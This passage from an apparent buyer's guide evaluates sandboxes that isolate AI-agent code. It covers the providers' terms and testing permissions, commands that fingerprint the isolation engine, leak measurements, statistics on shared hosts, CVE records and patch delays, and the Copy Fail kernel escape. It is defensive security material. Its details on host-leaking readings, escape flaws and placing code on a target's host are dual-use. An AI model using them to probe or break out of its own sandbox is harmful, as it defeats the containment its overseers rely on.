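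Daytona may use a customer's data only to provide the service to that customer, but E2B takes a perpetual licence to use and adapt what customers submit, both to provide the service and for "generally operating our business". A buyer with confidential spreadsheets would probably want narrower wording than E2B's.

Larger customers can negotiate these standard terms, and E2B invites customers to contact it about changes. Customers who negotiate could usefully ask for a higher limit for security incidents. They could also ask for a deadline for reporting incidents, because Daytona promises in its exhibit only to notify customers "without undue delay". Customers on the standard terms should keep a dated copy, because E2B can change its terms with immediate effect. Daytona gives thirty days' notice of material changes.

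### What published source code proves

E2B's *Built in the open* invites buyers to "audit the code, not a whitepaper". The company releases the software that runs its sandboxes under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can read, change and reuse it. A security team can see how E2B starts Firecracker, what limits it sets and how the control plane checks permissions. The team can also install the software in its own cloud account and attack it there. Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied self-hosted products this way and published their test code, so others can rerun it.

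E2B says customers can review "the exact code that enforces the boundary", but they cannot tell from reading it whether E2B's machines run an older version, a private patch or different settings. The code may also leave out important host settings, such as whether two tenants can share a processor core. An auditor with access to the machines could compare what they run with the published code, and hardware-signed evidence can sometimes show which software a machine started with.

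Daytona's hosted service appears to differ from its published code. The open-source runner that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined starts containers in privileged mode, without user namespaces. But Daytona says in its exhibit that it uses Sysbox, a container engine that maps root inside each sandbox to a user without privileges on the host. Daytona also mentioned Sysbox in an April security notice about its hosted service. If both accounts are right, the hosted service had an important protection that the published code lacked.

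Daytona's hosted containers apparently run on Sysbox rather than plain runc, though its technical pages leave this unclear. The containers still share the host's kernel.

On 11 June 2026, Daytona (2026) announced that it was making its production code private. The old repository remains public, but Daytona no longer maintains it. Daytona argues that AI can now search a public codebase for exploitable flaws faster than any human team, which makes publishing the code too risky for a company whose whole product is isolation. As evidence, it cites an AI system that found all twelve previously unknown flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

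The danger is real, but closing the code is only a partial defence. Attackers can still study the old repository for anything the current service has kept, and they can study Sysbox and the Linux kernel, which are open source. Defenders can use the same AI tools on their own code, as Daytona says it does. But customers can no longer check Daytona's current code for themselves. In October, Daytona published an eighteen-page security whitepaper on its isolation architecture and threat model, which anyone can download. The whitepaper is useful, but customers can't use it to test whether the service works as Daytona describes.

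### How claims change when resellers repeat them

Many companies buy sandboxes indirectly, as part of a product that runs on E2B or Daytona. The seller then restates the sandbox provider's isolation claim in its own words, which may be more or less careful than the original.

Dreadnode made E2B's broad "read or reach" claim more precise. It promises only that an agent can't read another sandbox's memory, processes or local files, and treats the network separately. It also holds E2B responsible for Firecracker and the machines, itself for checking users and credentials, and the customer for choosing which data and secrets go into the sandbox. A Dreadnode customer who wants evidence about the microVM boundary therefore needs E2B's audit and penetration test reports, and may have to ask Dreadnode to help get them.

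Agenta, a platform for running AI agents, states Daytona's isolation claim more strongly than Daytona does. Agenta's *Sandbox isolation and security* describes each Daytona sandbox as "a separate machine" and says that runs share nothing by default. But Daytona's default sandbox is a container, which has no kernel of its own. The description would fit if Agenta's software requested one of Daytona's virtual machines, but the page doesn't specify which class of sandbox it requests. Agenta operators can look up which snapshot their installation requests.

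Agenta is much more careful in describing its other option, which runs agents locally in a single container. It warns that one user's agent could then read another user's files, and even the operator's Daytona API key. A company using this option would be wrong to tell its customers "our agents run on Agenta, which isolates every run". Because that claim has passed through three companies, the customer should check Daytona's own wording.

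### Getting permission to test

A buyer who isn't satisfied with documents may want to test a sandbox. This usually requires permission, and the rules differ widely.

E2B forbids customers to "assess, probe, monitor, scan or test the vulnerability of any part" of its services. The clause contains no exception, but E2B reads its terms as allowing tests with prior written consent. The wording is broad enough that even harmless inspection might break the rule. E2B also bans storing malicious programs, so anyone who plans to run a real exploit should get consent for that as well.

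Daytona also requires written permission. Its security policy promises legal protection for good-faith research, and a tester could reasonably treat that as permission to test anything in scope. Testers would still be wise to confirm this with Daytona, since the public copy of the policy may be out of date. Modal requires security researchers to use a workspace whose name ends in their HackerOne username, so that it can tell them apart from attackers.

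AWS lets customers attack their own resources on listed services without asking, but it doesn't let them assess AWS's own services. Trying to escape from an AgentCore microVM would presumably count as assessing an AWS service. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS promises not to sue good-faith researchers, but it keeps the right to act against anyone who enters another customer's environment without authorization. It strongly encourages researchers to discuss their plans with its security team first.

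Microsoft is the most welcoming to outside testers. It encourages researchers to create test accounts and try to reach one from another, and to try to break out of shared service containers, such as those in Azure Functions. Testers must stop and report as soon as they succeed. Azure dynamic sessions seem to fit the spirit of what Microsoft allows, but its examples don't include them, so a tester should ask first.

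Google does not require customers to give notice before testing, but its *Cloud Security FAQ* says tests must affect only the customer's own projects. Customers can still run a serious test of GKE Sandbox under this rule, because code that escapes the sandbox reaches only their own node.

| Provider | Tests by customers | Attempts to escape | Reward for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Written consent first | Ask for consent that covers exploits | None mentioned on its security page |
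| Modal | Security research in a specially named workspace | Check the bounty's scope | Private bounty |
| Daytona | Written permission first | In scope under its security policy | $100 to $1,000 |
| AWS | Own resources on listed services | Talk to AWS's security team first | Disclosure program; no payment mentioned |
| Microsoft | Own resources | Encouraged for shared service containers | $1,250 to $60,000, sometimes more |
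| Google | Own projects, without notice | Must not affect other customers | Vulnerability reward program |

A request to E2B or Daytona for consent to test should include the account, the dates, the class of sandbox, the kinds of test and what the tester will do if an escape works. The tester could sensibly offer to follow Microsoft's rule, which is to stop at once, touch nobody else's data and report the flaw.

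## Test a sandbox from inside

A tester who has permission can often work out which class of engine a sandbox runs on without attacking anything. A Linux system describes itself in files that programs can read, and engines differ in how much of that description they replace with their own. The checks below only read such files or run ordinary commands. (E2B's terms are so broad that a careful customer would ask for consent even for these.)

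### Nine readings and what they reveal

The customer should create the sandbox with exactly the settings its application uses, because a different setting may start a different engine.

| Reading | Command | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel version | `uname -r` | gVisor's name, a guest kernel or a server's kernel |
| Kernel log | `dmesg` | gVisor's invented messages, or a virtual machine's startup record |
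| Devices | `ls /dev` | A short list made for the sandbox, or the host's full list |
| Processor | `cat /proc/cpuinfo` | The real model, a generic name or "unknown" |
| Memory | `free -m` | The sandbox's own memory or the host's |
| Memory limit | `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | The limit on a container, to compare with `free` |
| Disks | `cat /proc/partitions` and `cat /sys/block/*/device/serial` | Virtual disks, or the host's disks with their serial numbers |
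| Product name | `cat /sys/class/dmi/id/product_name` | The cloud or virtual machine monitor underneath |
| User mapping | `cat /proc/self/uid_map` | Whether root in a container is also root on its host |

The kernel version is the quickest clue to how a sandbox is isolated. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* lists `4.19.0-gvisor` as the expected version under gVisor, while the host runs 6.12.94+. A suffix such as `-generic`, which Ubuntu gives its standard kernels, suggests that the sandbox is using an ordinary server's kernel, but this isn't conclusive because a virtual machine can run Ubuntu too.

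Agent Sandbox's *Enabling Kata Containers on GKE* tells operators to compare the kernel version inside the sandbox with the host's, and says a difference "proves" that the sandbox has its own virtual machine. But gVisor also produces a difference, without a virtual machine. Customers of a hosted service can't make the comparison anyway, because they can't see the host's version.

A customer can check whether a sandbox uses gVisor by trying to read the kernel log. An ordinary container usually isn't allowed to read it, while gVisor's kernel returns joke messages written by its developers, such as "Forking spaghetti code...", which change each time.

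The customer can check memory by comparing the total that `free` reports with the amount ordered. A virtual machine reports slightly less than that amount because its kernel reserves some memory. If a sandbox sold with 1 GiB reports 64 GiB, `free` is showing the total for a larger machine.

The product name often identifies the cloud. It is "Amazon EC2" on AWS's machines and "Google Compute Engine" on Google's. In GKE's microVMs, it is `cloud-hypervisor`, the name of the virtual machine monitor.

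The user mapping matters mainly for containers. If the line is `0 0 4294967295`, root in the sandbox has the same user ID outside it. That is normal in a virtual machine, where "outside" still means within the guest. In one of Daytona's hosted containers, it would be a reason to ask Daytona about its setup, because the Sysbox engine it says it uses should prevent this mapping.

Many Linux systems also include `systemd-detect-virt`, a command that tries to identify the virtualization it is running under. According to systemd's manual, it reports only the innermost layer by default, so a container inside a virtual machine shows up as a container. The options `--container` and `--vm` each limit the check to one kind of virtualization, so a tester should run the command once with each.

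Saving dated results and repeating the readings automatically can help a customer spot changes to the sandbox. Modal, for example, reserves the right to change its default engine. A customer that checks for `4.19.0-gvisor` every morning would probably notice such a change before reading about it in the release notes.

### Twenty-eight probes on five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov took readings like these systematically. They installed E2B, microsandbox, arrakis, gVisor and Daytona on one physical server rented from the hosting company Hetzner. The server ran Ubuntu 24.04 with no virtualization underneath, and had 64 GiB of memory and a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor.

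The researchers ran 28 probes in a sandbox from each product and compared the results with the same readings on the host. All 140 readings were taken within 401 milliseconds, so the host had little time to change between them. They counted a leak when a sandbox returned identifying information about the host.

| Product | Engine class | Leaks | Sandbox's own value | Inconclusive | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
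| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 2 | 21 | 1 | 4 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Results were inconclusive when a setting matched on the host and in the sandbox for a harmless reason. For example, the researchers' program ran as root on the host, and some sandboxes also ran code as root, so identical rights didn't show that anything had leaked.

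Arrakis leaked only the processor's name. gVisor leaked the server's total memory and hardware product name. Daytona leaked all three, plus the host's kernel version, the processor's microcode revision, the list of hardware interrupts and four facts about the disks, including the serial numbers of the server's two Samsung drives. Those serial numbers identify the machine until the drives are replaced.

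The kernel strings separated the classes well. Daytona's sandbox returned the host's version, `6.8.0-100-generic`. gVisor returned `4.19.0-gvisor`, and the three microVM products returned `6.1.158`, `6.12.8+` and `6.12.68`. The number of devices also varied, from 15 under gVisor to 128 in E2B and 268 in Daytona.

Device counts are harder to interpret. E2B's 128 devices belong to its guest kernel, and Linux creates dozens of entries for text terminals that nobody uses. Daytona's 268 probably reflect the privileged mode in its open-source runner, which exposes the host's devices to the container. An ordinary Docker container without privileged mode lists fewer than twenty, much like gVisor, so a customer can't tell from a short list which of those two a sandbox uses.

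Processor names can mislead too. On this Ryzen server, E2B and microsandbox both reported a generic name from AMD's EPYC range, because the monitor supplies the name regardless of the real processor. gVisor reported "unknown". A customer can't rely on this file to check whether E2B's sandboxes run on a processor with a particular hardware flaw.

Even the count of ten for Daytona can change between runs. In an earlier run on the same server, a leftover virtual disk on the host made the host's list of disk partitions differ from the one inside the sandbox, so the researchers didn't count the list as a leak. They recommend treating the partition result as variable, but Daytona leaked the disk models and serial numbers in every run.

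The researchers' finding that none of the five products revealed how long the host had been running looks doubtful. An ordinary container normally reveals this, and a program that compares two readings can easily misjudge a number that changes constantly. Someone testing a container should check `/proc/uptime` themselves.

The study also covers only one server, one configuration of each product, and software that the researchers installed themselves. E2B's and Daytona's hosted services may produce different readings, so customers have good reason to take them again there.

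### Daytona's own warning about its readings

The memory result for Daytona agrees with the company's warning that `free` shows the host's memory. Daytona tells customers to read the sandbox's real limits from cgroup files instead. `memory.max` contains the memory limit in bytes. `cpu.max` contains two numbers, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of processor cores.

Daytona gives the warning for sandboxes in general, but it shouldn't apply to its virtual machines. A customer can check this by creating one sandbox from the `daytona-small` snapshot and another from `daytona-vm-small`, each with 1 GiB of memory, and running `free` in both. If `free` reports about 1 GiB in the second and far more in the first, the two classes differ as Daytona describes.

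### Why fewer leaks don't mean a stronger boundary

A leak count measures how thoroughly an engine hides the host, not how well it contains an attacker. The three kinds of engine also leak for different reasons. Arrakis leaks the real processor name because Cloud Hypervisor passes it through by default, a setting an operator could change. gVisor's two leaks are files that its developers haven't yet replaced. Most of Daytona's leaks occur because it shares the host's kernel, so they do provide some evidence about its isolation boundary.

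microsandbox shows how badly the count works as a ranking. It leaked nothing, like E2B, but by default it applied none of the seven extra layers of protection that the researchers looked for around each engine. gVisor leaked twice and applied four of them. And arrakis, with its single leak, was the product that let ordinary code open a working interface to KVM.

Leaks help attackers, because someone who can read a host's kernel version and microcode revision can look up which flaws the provider hasn't fixed. The same readings also help customers check whether the provider installs updates. E2B customers can't check the host's kernel this way, because E2B's sandboxes hide it.

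Some important facts can't be read from inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had to examine the engines from the host to learn that Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls and gVisor's allows 84. A program in the sandbox can read the `Seccomp` line in `/proc/self/status`, but in a microVM that line describes a filter inside the guest, not Firecracker's own.

Measuring from the host can also give misleading results. The researchers first checked only the main thread of arrakis's monitor and found no filter. When they later checked all 33 threads, they found a filter on 32 of them.

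### Why 5 of 14 and 7 of 14 don't rank gVisor and E2B

The researchers tried 14 risky operations, including mounting a temporary file system, adding a key to the kernel's key store and opening the performance counters. gVisor allowed five of them and E2B allowed seven. Trying these operations goes further than passive reading, so a customer shouldn't do it on a hosted service without explicit consent.

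When a program asks to mount a file system, the Sentry handles the request under gVisor, and the guest's Linux kernel handles it in E2B. Both products count as allowing the feature, though the host's kernel hasn't mounted anything in either case. The difference of two features therefore doesn't by itself show that gVisor is safer.

An attacker who takes over the Sentry or the guest kernel still has to get from there to the host, and none of the 14 probes tests that step.

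The first step is probably easier in E2B, because the guest runs real Linux and published Linux exploits may work there. They generally won't work against the Sentry. However, part of gVisor's low score may reflect missing features. Programs that use `io_uring`, a fast way to read and write files, get an error because gVisor doesn't offer it. Leaving out a feature makes the sandbox safer but less useful.

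E2B cites an exploit called Copy Fail to show why it matters whose kernel has the flaw. The exploit corrupts the page cache, where a kernel keeps copies of files in memory. If containers share a kernel, the corruption can reach every tenant on the host. Each E2B sandbox has its own page cache, so corrupting it would damage only that sandbox.

Even a perfect count of reachable features would show only which code an attacker can exercise, not how many mistakes that code contains.

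### Three unnamed sandboxes

Suppose the data-analysis company from the earlier example is comparing three providers that won't name their engines. It orders a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from each and takes the readings. These values are invented, but they follow the patterns in the study.

| Reading | Sandbox A | Sandbox B | Sandbox C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel version | 6.1.158 | 4.19.0-gvisor | 6.8.0-100-generic |
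| Kernel log | Ordinary Linux startup messages | Jokes | Permission denied |
| Total memory | 1.9 GiB | 64 GiB | 64 GiB |
| Memory limit file | Missing | 2 GiB | 2 GiB |
| Processor | Generic AMD EPYC | Unknown | A specific AMD EPYC model |
| Devices | 128 | 15 | 16 |
| Disk model | Unreadable | Unreadable | Readable |
| Product name | Missing | Google Compute Engine | Google Compute Engine |

**Sandbox A is probably a microVM.** It reports its own memory, and its kernel log records a normal startup, which suggests a complete Linux kernel booted there. A full virtual machine would also fit these readings, but one with many emulated devices would normally have a product name. The company can't tell from the readings whether the monitor is Firecracker. A GKE microVM would have shown the name Cloud Hypervisor.

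**Sandbox B is almost certainly gVisor.** The kernel version alone would make gVisor a fair guess, and the log, processor name and memory total are all consistent with it. Both gVisor and ordinary containers leak the memory total, so the 64 GiB figure doesn't distinguish between them.

**Sandbox C looks like a container.** Its memory limit is 2 GiB but the system reports 64 GiB, its kernel version has Ubuntu's standard suffix, and code inside it can read details of one of the host's disks. It has only 16 devices, unlike the Daytona sandbox in the study, so it probably doesn't run in privileged mode.

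The inference depends on several readings that agree. If sandbox C had reported 64 GiB but otherwise looked like sandbox A, the sensible conclusion would be that the company didn't know, or that somebody had ordered the wrong size.

### How the inference fails

The product name shows that sandbox C's container is on a machine rented from Google, but the readings don't show who else is using that machine. Rejecting sandbox C because its customers share a kernel could therefore be a mistake. The provider might start a separate 64 GiB virtual machine for each customer and run only that customer's containers in it. The readings would be the same as if forty other customers shared the machine, but the company would have the virtual machine boundary it wanted between itself and other customers.

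`systemd-detect-virt` doesn't solve this, because it would presumably report a container and a virtual machine with both options, and both reports would be correct. The company has to ask the provider whether different customers' containers ever run in the same virtual machine.

Tests inside a sandbox can also miss a leak between users. They give the same readings whether a microVM serves one sandbox or the customer's own application reuses it for fifty users, and in the second case one user may be able to find another's files.

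Engines and operators can also change the strings a sandbox reports. Some of the study's readings were already false, since there is no Linux 4.19 underneath gVisor and no EPYC processor in that server. Operators can also have good reasons for changing what a sandbox reports. For example, the open-source tool LXCFS replaces the memory report in a container so that `free` shows the container's limit. A container with LXCFS would pass the memory test even though it shares a kernel with its neighbours.

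Google Cloud warns customers that anything reported from within a sandbox "is untrustworthy, because it could be defective or malicious". Customers of a hosted service can't query the cluster for a Pod's runtime class instead, and the provider they are checking controls most of the information they get.

These readings are therefore most useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a missing setting or an outdated comparison table. If a provider advertises microVMs but the sandbox returns a standard server kernel and physical disk serial numbers, the customer has good reason to ask why. A result that matches the provider's claim is weaker evidence, because a dishonest provider could have faked it.

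### What a clean result from two accounts is worth

A customer may also want to know whether its sandboxes share hosts with other customers' sandboxes. To check, it can open two accounts, start a sandbox in each and compare readings that identify the host, such as physical disk serial numbers. If the readings match, the two sandboxes are on the same machine. Suppose the customer tests 50 pairs and never sees a match.

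Call the true chance that a pair shares a host *p*. The chance that one pair doesn't share is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent pairs all fail to share is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The customer wants the largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a clean result. By the usual 95% standard, that is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

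The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this comes to roughly 3/*n*. Doctors use the same rule for complications that haven't happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients.

| Pairs with no match | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
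| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 50 clean pairs, as many as 6% of pairs could still share a host. That figure depends on several assumptions, some of them hard to satisfy.

**The test must recognize every shared host.** If it recognizes only a fraction *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*). With 50 pairs and a test that catches 40% of cases, the limit is 15%. If the test catches none, a clean result is no evidence that the sandboxes run on separate hosts. This is a serious problem when testing E2B, because the customer has nothing to match if a sandbox leaks no facts about its host.

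Clues that used to work have disappeared. *Benchmarking Parallelism in FaaS Platforms* (2020) reports that containers on IBM's cloud revealed the uptime of the virtual machine beneath them. The researchers grouped similar uptimes and inferred that each machine held up to 32 containers, though they said the method was not fully reliable. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) reports that network delays no longer showed whether two virtual machines shared a host. A test based on the processor's shared cache found only some of the shared hosts, because two virtual machines on one server may use different caches. Such a test is also much closer to an attack than reading a file is, so customers would need permission.

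**The pairs must be independent.** Providers rarely place sandboxes at random. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) examines how services that run small functions choose a machine. OpenWhisk, an open-source system, derives a list of preferred servers from the function and tries them in order, so repeated requests tend to run on the same server. Other schedulers start with one server and add more as the load grows, or group functions that need the same software packages.

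If a scheduler keeps each account on its own few hosts, 50 pairs started in the same minute may amount to one observation repeated 50 times. If a customer starts ten pairs on each of five days, it may be more accurate to count five observations than 50, which makes the exact upper limit 45%. Spreading the pairs over weeks, times of day and sandbox sizes helps, but the customer can't see the scheduler and so can't be sure the pairs are independent.

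**The two test accounts must resemble those of the strangers the customer is worried about.** A provider might keep free accounts on separate machines from paying ones, so a test with two free accounts would reveal little about an Enterprise plan. An attacker would also try to share a host deliberately. Shao and colleagues learned how the scheduler in Microsoft's Azure Functions behaves through the normal customer interface, and used this to get functions from two different accounts onto the same host in all five of their trials. The 3/*n* limit doesn't cover such attempts because it assumes ordinary placement.

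**The rate must stay the same.** A provider that adds customers or changes its scheduler after the test makes the old result obsolete.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a low rate of shared hosts between two particular accounts doesn't rule out constant sharing with other customers. If a provider places sandboxes at random across 1,000 hosts, with dozens of tenants on every host, two given sandboxes share a host only once in a thousand times, so 50 pairs would all be on separate hosts about 95% of the time. The customer would need about 3,000 pairs with no shared host to lower the upper limit to that rate. With only 20 hosts, each pair has a 5% chance of sharing, and 50 pairs would all be on separate hosts less than 8% of the time.

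The test is more useful for checking a promise of dedicated hosts. If the customer pays for machines that nobody else can use, a sandbox from its second, ordinary account should never run on one. A single match between the two accounts on a physical disk's serial number would be strong evidence that the provider had broken the promise.

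## Check the engine's record of flaws and how fast the provider patches

A customer who knows which engine a sandbox runs on can look up the engine's published flaws. Most have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of security flaws. But the catalogue doesn't show which flaws the provider has fixed, and the fixes depend more on the provider than on the engine's developers.

### From a reported flaw to a fixed sandbox

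A fix usually reaches a customer in five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the engine's developers.
2. The developers release a fixed version.
3. The provider changes its version pin, the exact engine version that its product uses until someone changes it.
4. The provider installs the new version on every host.
5. Sandboxes that were already running stop or restart. A running microVM keeps the copy of the monitor it started with, so it doesn't benefit from the fix until then.

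The engine's developers rarely cause delays in patching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the dates when flaws were published with the dates of the fixed releases. Every fix for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor came out on the day the flaw was announced, as did the fixes for 15 of the 16 flaws in runc's history. The fix for the other runc flaw took 26 days.

gVisor's developers do it the other way round. They fix a flaw, release the new version and request a CVE number much later. For the four gVisor flaws published since 2023, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. Operators who update regularly were protected long before they heard of the flaw, but an operator who installs only announced security fixes would have stayed exposed for months.

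The provider's steps vary far more. Among the products in the study, the delay in changing the version pin ranged from zero to at least 471 days. During that time, anyone can read about the flaw and look for products that still have it.

### Eleven flaws in two years

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the flaws published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

| Engine | Published flaws | Could let code reach the host | Other flaws |
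|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | One leak of host data |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Two leaks of host data, one gain of rights inside the sandbox |
| runc | 4 | 4 | None |
| libkrun, used by microsandbox | 0 | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not sorted | Not sorted |

A count for the 24 months to December 2026 would exclude at least one runc flaw, from September 2024, and include any flaws published since May. The escapes described later in this section wouldn't change the engines' rows, because the flaws were in the kernel.

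The types of flaw reflect each engine's design. runc has to prepare files and mounts on the host's own kernel, and an attacker can try to swap one of them while it does so. Three of its four recent flaws were variations on this attack, and all three were published on 5 November 2025. Of the 16 flaws in runc's history, 13 allowed some kind of escape. gVisor's two leaks came from weak random numbers, and its only published escape dates from 2018.

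The kernel's 3,500 flaws can't be compared directly with the counts in the other rows, because containers on a shared kernel are exposed to far more of those flaws than microVMs or gVisor are.

### Three flaws in microVM engines

Before 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov worked on the assumption that Firecracker had no published escape. They dropped it after two announcements that year. (Their own list also includes a possible Firecracker escape from before 2021, so the assumption was already doubtful.)

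The first, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), came out on 23 January. It concerns the jailer, a companion program that confines Firecracker in case an attacker gets out of the virtual machine. A misleading file link could make the jailer overwrite a file of the attacker's choice on the host. Overwriting a file is serious but is not the same as running code, and the study's severity score is a moderate 6.0 out of 10.

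AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published on 7 April, describes the second flaw, which scored 8.7 and is in how Firecracker emulates devices. Someone with administrator rights in the guest could write outside the memory meant for a device, crash the monitor and possibly run code on the host. The flaw is only in the optional PCI mode, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS said that none of its services were affected and credited Anthropic with reporting the flaw.

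Cloud Hypervisor's flaw, CVE-2026-45782, is worse in one respect because it was in the default configuration. While handling a virtual disk, the monitor could keep using memory it had already freed. The project warned on 14 May that an attacker could use this for a full escape. Northflank mainly uses Cloud Hypervisor, and so does GKE's microVM option, so customers of either should ask whether their sandboxes run version 51.2, 52.0 or later.

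Nobody had published a complete working escape based on any of the three by the time of the study. Still, they showed that salespeople could no longer safely claim that "microVMs have no published escapes".

Severity scores are also not fully reliable. Two official sources scored another Cloud Hypervisor flaw at 7.2 and 9.1, because one classed it as a local attack and the other as a network attack.

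### Why zero flaws is weak evidence

libkrun has the cleanest record in the table, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank it. They found no published academic study of its security and no sign that its developers test it systematically for such flaws. An engine's record can be clean because it has few bugs, because nobody has looked for them, or because the developers fixed them without an announcement.

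A calculation shows how much the second possibility matters. Suppose an engine has *b* serious bugs, each with a chance *d* of being found and published within two years. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of a clean record over those two years is (1 − *d*)^*b*.

An engine with more bugs can be more likely to have a clean record if it has been studied less. In a made-up example, a little-studied engine has 20 serious bugs, each with a 2% chance of discovery. The chance that none has been found is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For a heavily studied engine with only two bugs, each with a 50% chance of discovery, that chance is 25%.

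So a buyer who sees no recorded flaws should find out how hard people have looked for them. One good sign is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it fail. Fuzzing that runs continuously and keeps the useful inputs it finds reaches deeper into the code than occasional testing.

| Engine | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, with results on a public dashboard |
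| Linux kernel | Continuous, with results on a public dashboard |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Tests for 18 components, but the project only checks that they compile |
| runc | Two narrow tests that an outside service runs |
| Firecracker | A setting that helps outsiders fuzz it, but no fuzzer |
| libkrun | None found |

No microVM engine in the study has continuous public fuzzing. AWS probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge, but customers can't see the results.

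The flaw of 14 May was in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk code, one of the 18 components. The project had written a test for that component but didn't run it. A reviewer from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found the bug by hand. Running the test might have revealed it earlier.

Fuzzing can miss serious flaws for years. The researchers traced five recent flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no evidence that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. That sample may understate what fuzzing finds, because bugs that gVisor's fuzzer catches early may never get a CVE number and so would not be included. The Linux kernel is a better argument against relying on fuzzing. It is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet in 2026 researchers found serious flaws in it that were nine and sixteen years old.

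### How long products kept old versions

Arrakis, which runs on Cloud Hypervisor, had the longest delay in the study. The arrakis developers set the default Cloud Hypervisor version in February 2025 and hadn't changed it 471 days later. In that time, Cloud Hypervisor's developers released 12 versions and fixed both flaws in the table above, but arrakis users who kept the default received none of these updates.

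Self-hosted Daytona did much better, even though it uses the engine with the worst record. Its standard instructions install a recent Docker, whose bundled runc includes all four fixes. Someone who installed runc from Ubuntu's archive instead would have had none of them, because Ubuntu judged three too intrusive to add to its older package and hadn't released the fourth. Neither result applies to Daytona's hosted service, which the company says runs on Sysbox.

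Andronchik and Lokhmakov reported that E2B's self-hosted software had kept the same default Firecracker version, 1.14.1, for 399 days, since 17 April 2025. This may be the study's most quoted figure.

That date is probably wrong. According to Ecosyste.ms' *fc-versions*, a record of the public repository where E2B builds its Firecracker versions, E2B created the repository only on 7 December 2025. In *Move memfile dirty tracking to Firecracker*, E2B developer ValentaTomas (2026) was still discussing in February 2026 whether to add a change to versions 1.12 and 1.10. That would be odd if E2B had moved to 1.14.1 ten months earlier. If the build came from that repository, the default was at most about 165 days old at the time of the study.

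The more important delay doesn't depend on that date. Firecracker's developers fixed CVE-2026-5747 on 7 April, and 44 days later E2B's self-hosted default was still an affected version. That version is vulnerable only if E2B's software starts Firecracker in PCI mode, which self-hosting operators can check by searching the code for `--enable-pci`.

E2B's hosted service may run a newer Firecracker build than the default in its public code. According to E2B's *fc-versions*, the company gives a new build to some hosted users, then to all of them, and only then changes the public default. Customers therefore can't use that default to tell which version they have.

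A version number may not show whether a flaw has been fixed. E2B adds its own changes to Firecracker 1.14.1, and the researchers couldn't tell from public files whether those changes include the fix for the jailer. Linux vendors also add fixes to old kernels without changing the main version number. Asking a provider about a particular CVE is therefore safer than asking for a version number and looking it up.

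### Copy Fail as a test of containers

In the spring of 2026, every provider faced the same Linux kernel flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). An ordinary program could use it to corrupt cached files and become administrator. The flaw had been in the part of the kernel that lets programs use its encryption functions since 2017.

According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), researchers reported the flaw on 23 March, and Linux developers added the fix to their public code on 1 April. The announcement came on 29 April. A day later, the university counted 91 public exploits and passed on reports of real attacks.

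Containers on a shared kernel were directly exposed. In a microVM, the same attack reaches only the guest kernel. It largely fails against gVisor because gVisor's Sentry handles the program's system calls itself.

E2B told customers on 30 April that its sandboxes weren't affected. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, gives two reasons. Each sandbox has its own kernel, and E2B builds that kernel without the vulnerable encryption feature because agents don't need it. The second reason is more impressive because the attack fails even inside the sandbox. Srnka also suggests asking providers that use containers whether they have patched every host kernel, how long they were exposed, and whether one tenant could have altered another's cached files.

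Daytona's *Security Update* (2026), published the same day, answers all three. Daytona fixed every host within 12 hours of the announcement, partly by installing new kernels and partly by blocking the vulnerable feature. Before that, code in a Daytona sandbox could trigger the flaw, and on hosts with several tenants it could have altered cached files that other tenants' sandboxes could see. In its tests, Daytona found no way to use the flaw to take over the host.

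This notice was candid, and it confirms that sandboxes of different customers shared a host's kernel, which Daytona's technical pages leave unclear. Daytona stopped accepting new customers until it had finished, so that nobody could sign up to attack the others, and replaced the credentials its hosts used. Its trust center calls the danger to other tenants "theoretical", but its own test results suggest a more serious risk.

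Two further details weaken the reassurance slightly. Daytona found no sign of an attack in its logs, but Srnka points out that the altered files exist only in memory and leave nothing on the disk to find. The 12 hours are also counted from the announcement, when the fix had already been public for 28 days and a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from it. Daytona was not alone in this, because many Linux distributions had no fixed kernel to offer on 29 April. Docker told its users that Ubuntu didn't have one yet, and that they could upgrade Docker Engine to 29.4.3 instead.

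Modal doesn't appear to have published a notice about Copy Fail. Its sandboxes were probably safe because they ran on gVisor at the time, but a customer who has to satisfy a security team would still want Modal to confirm that in writing.

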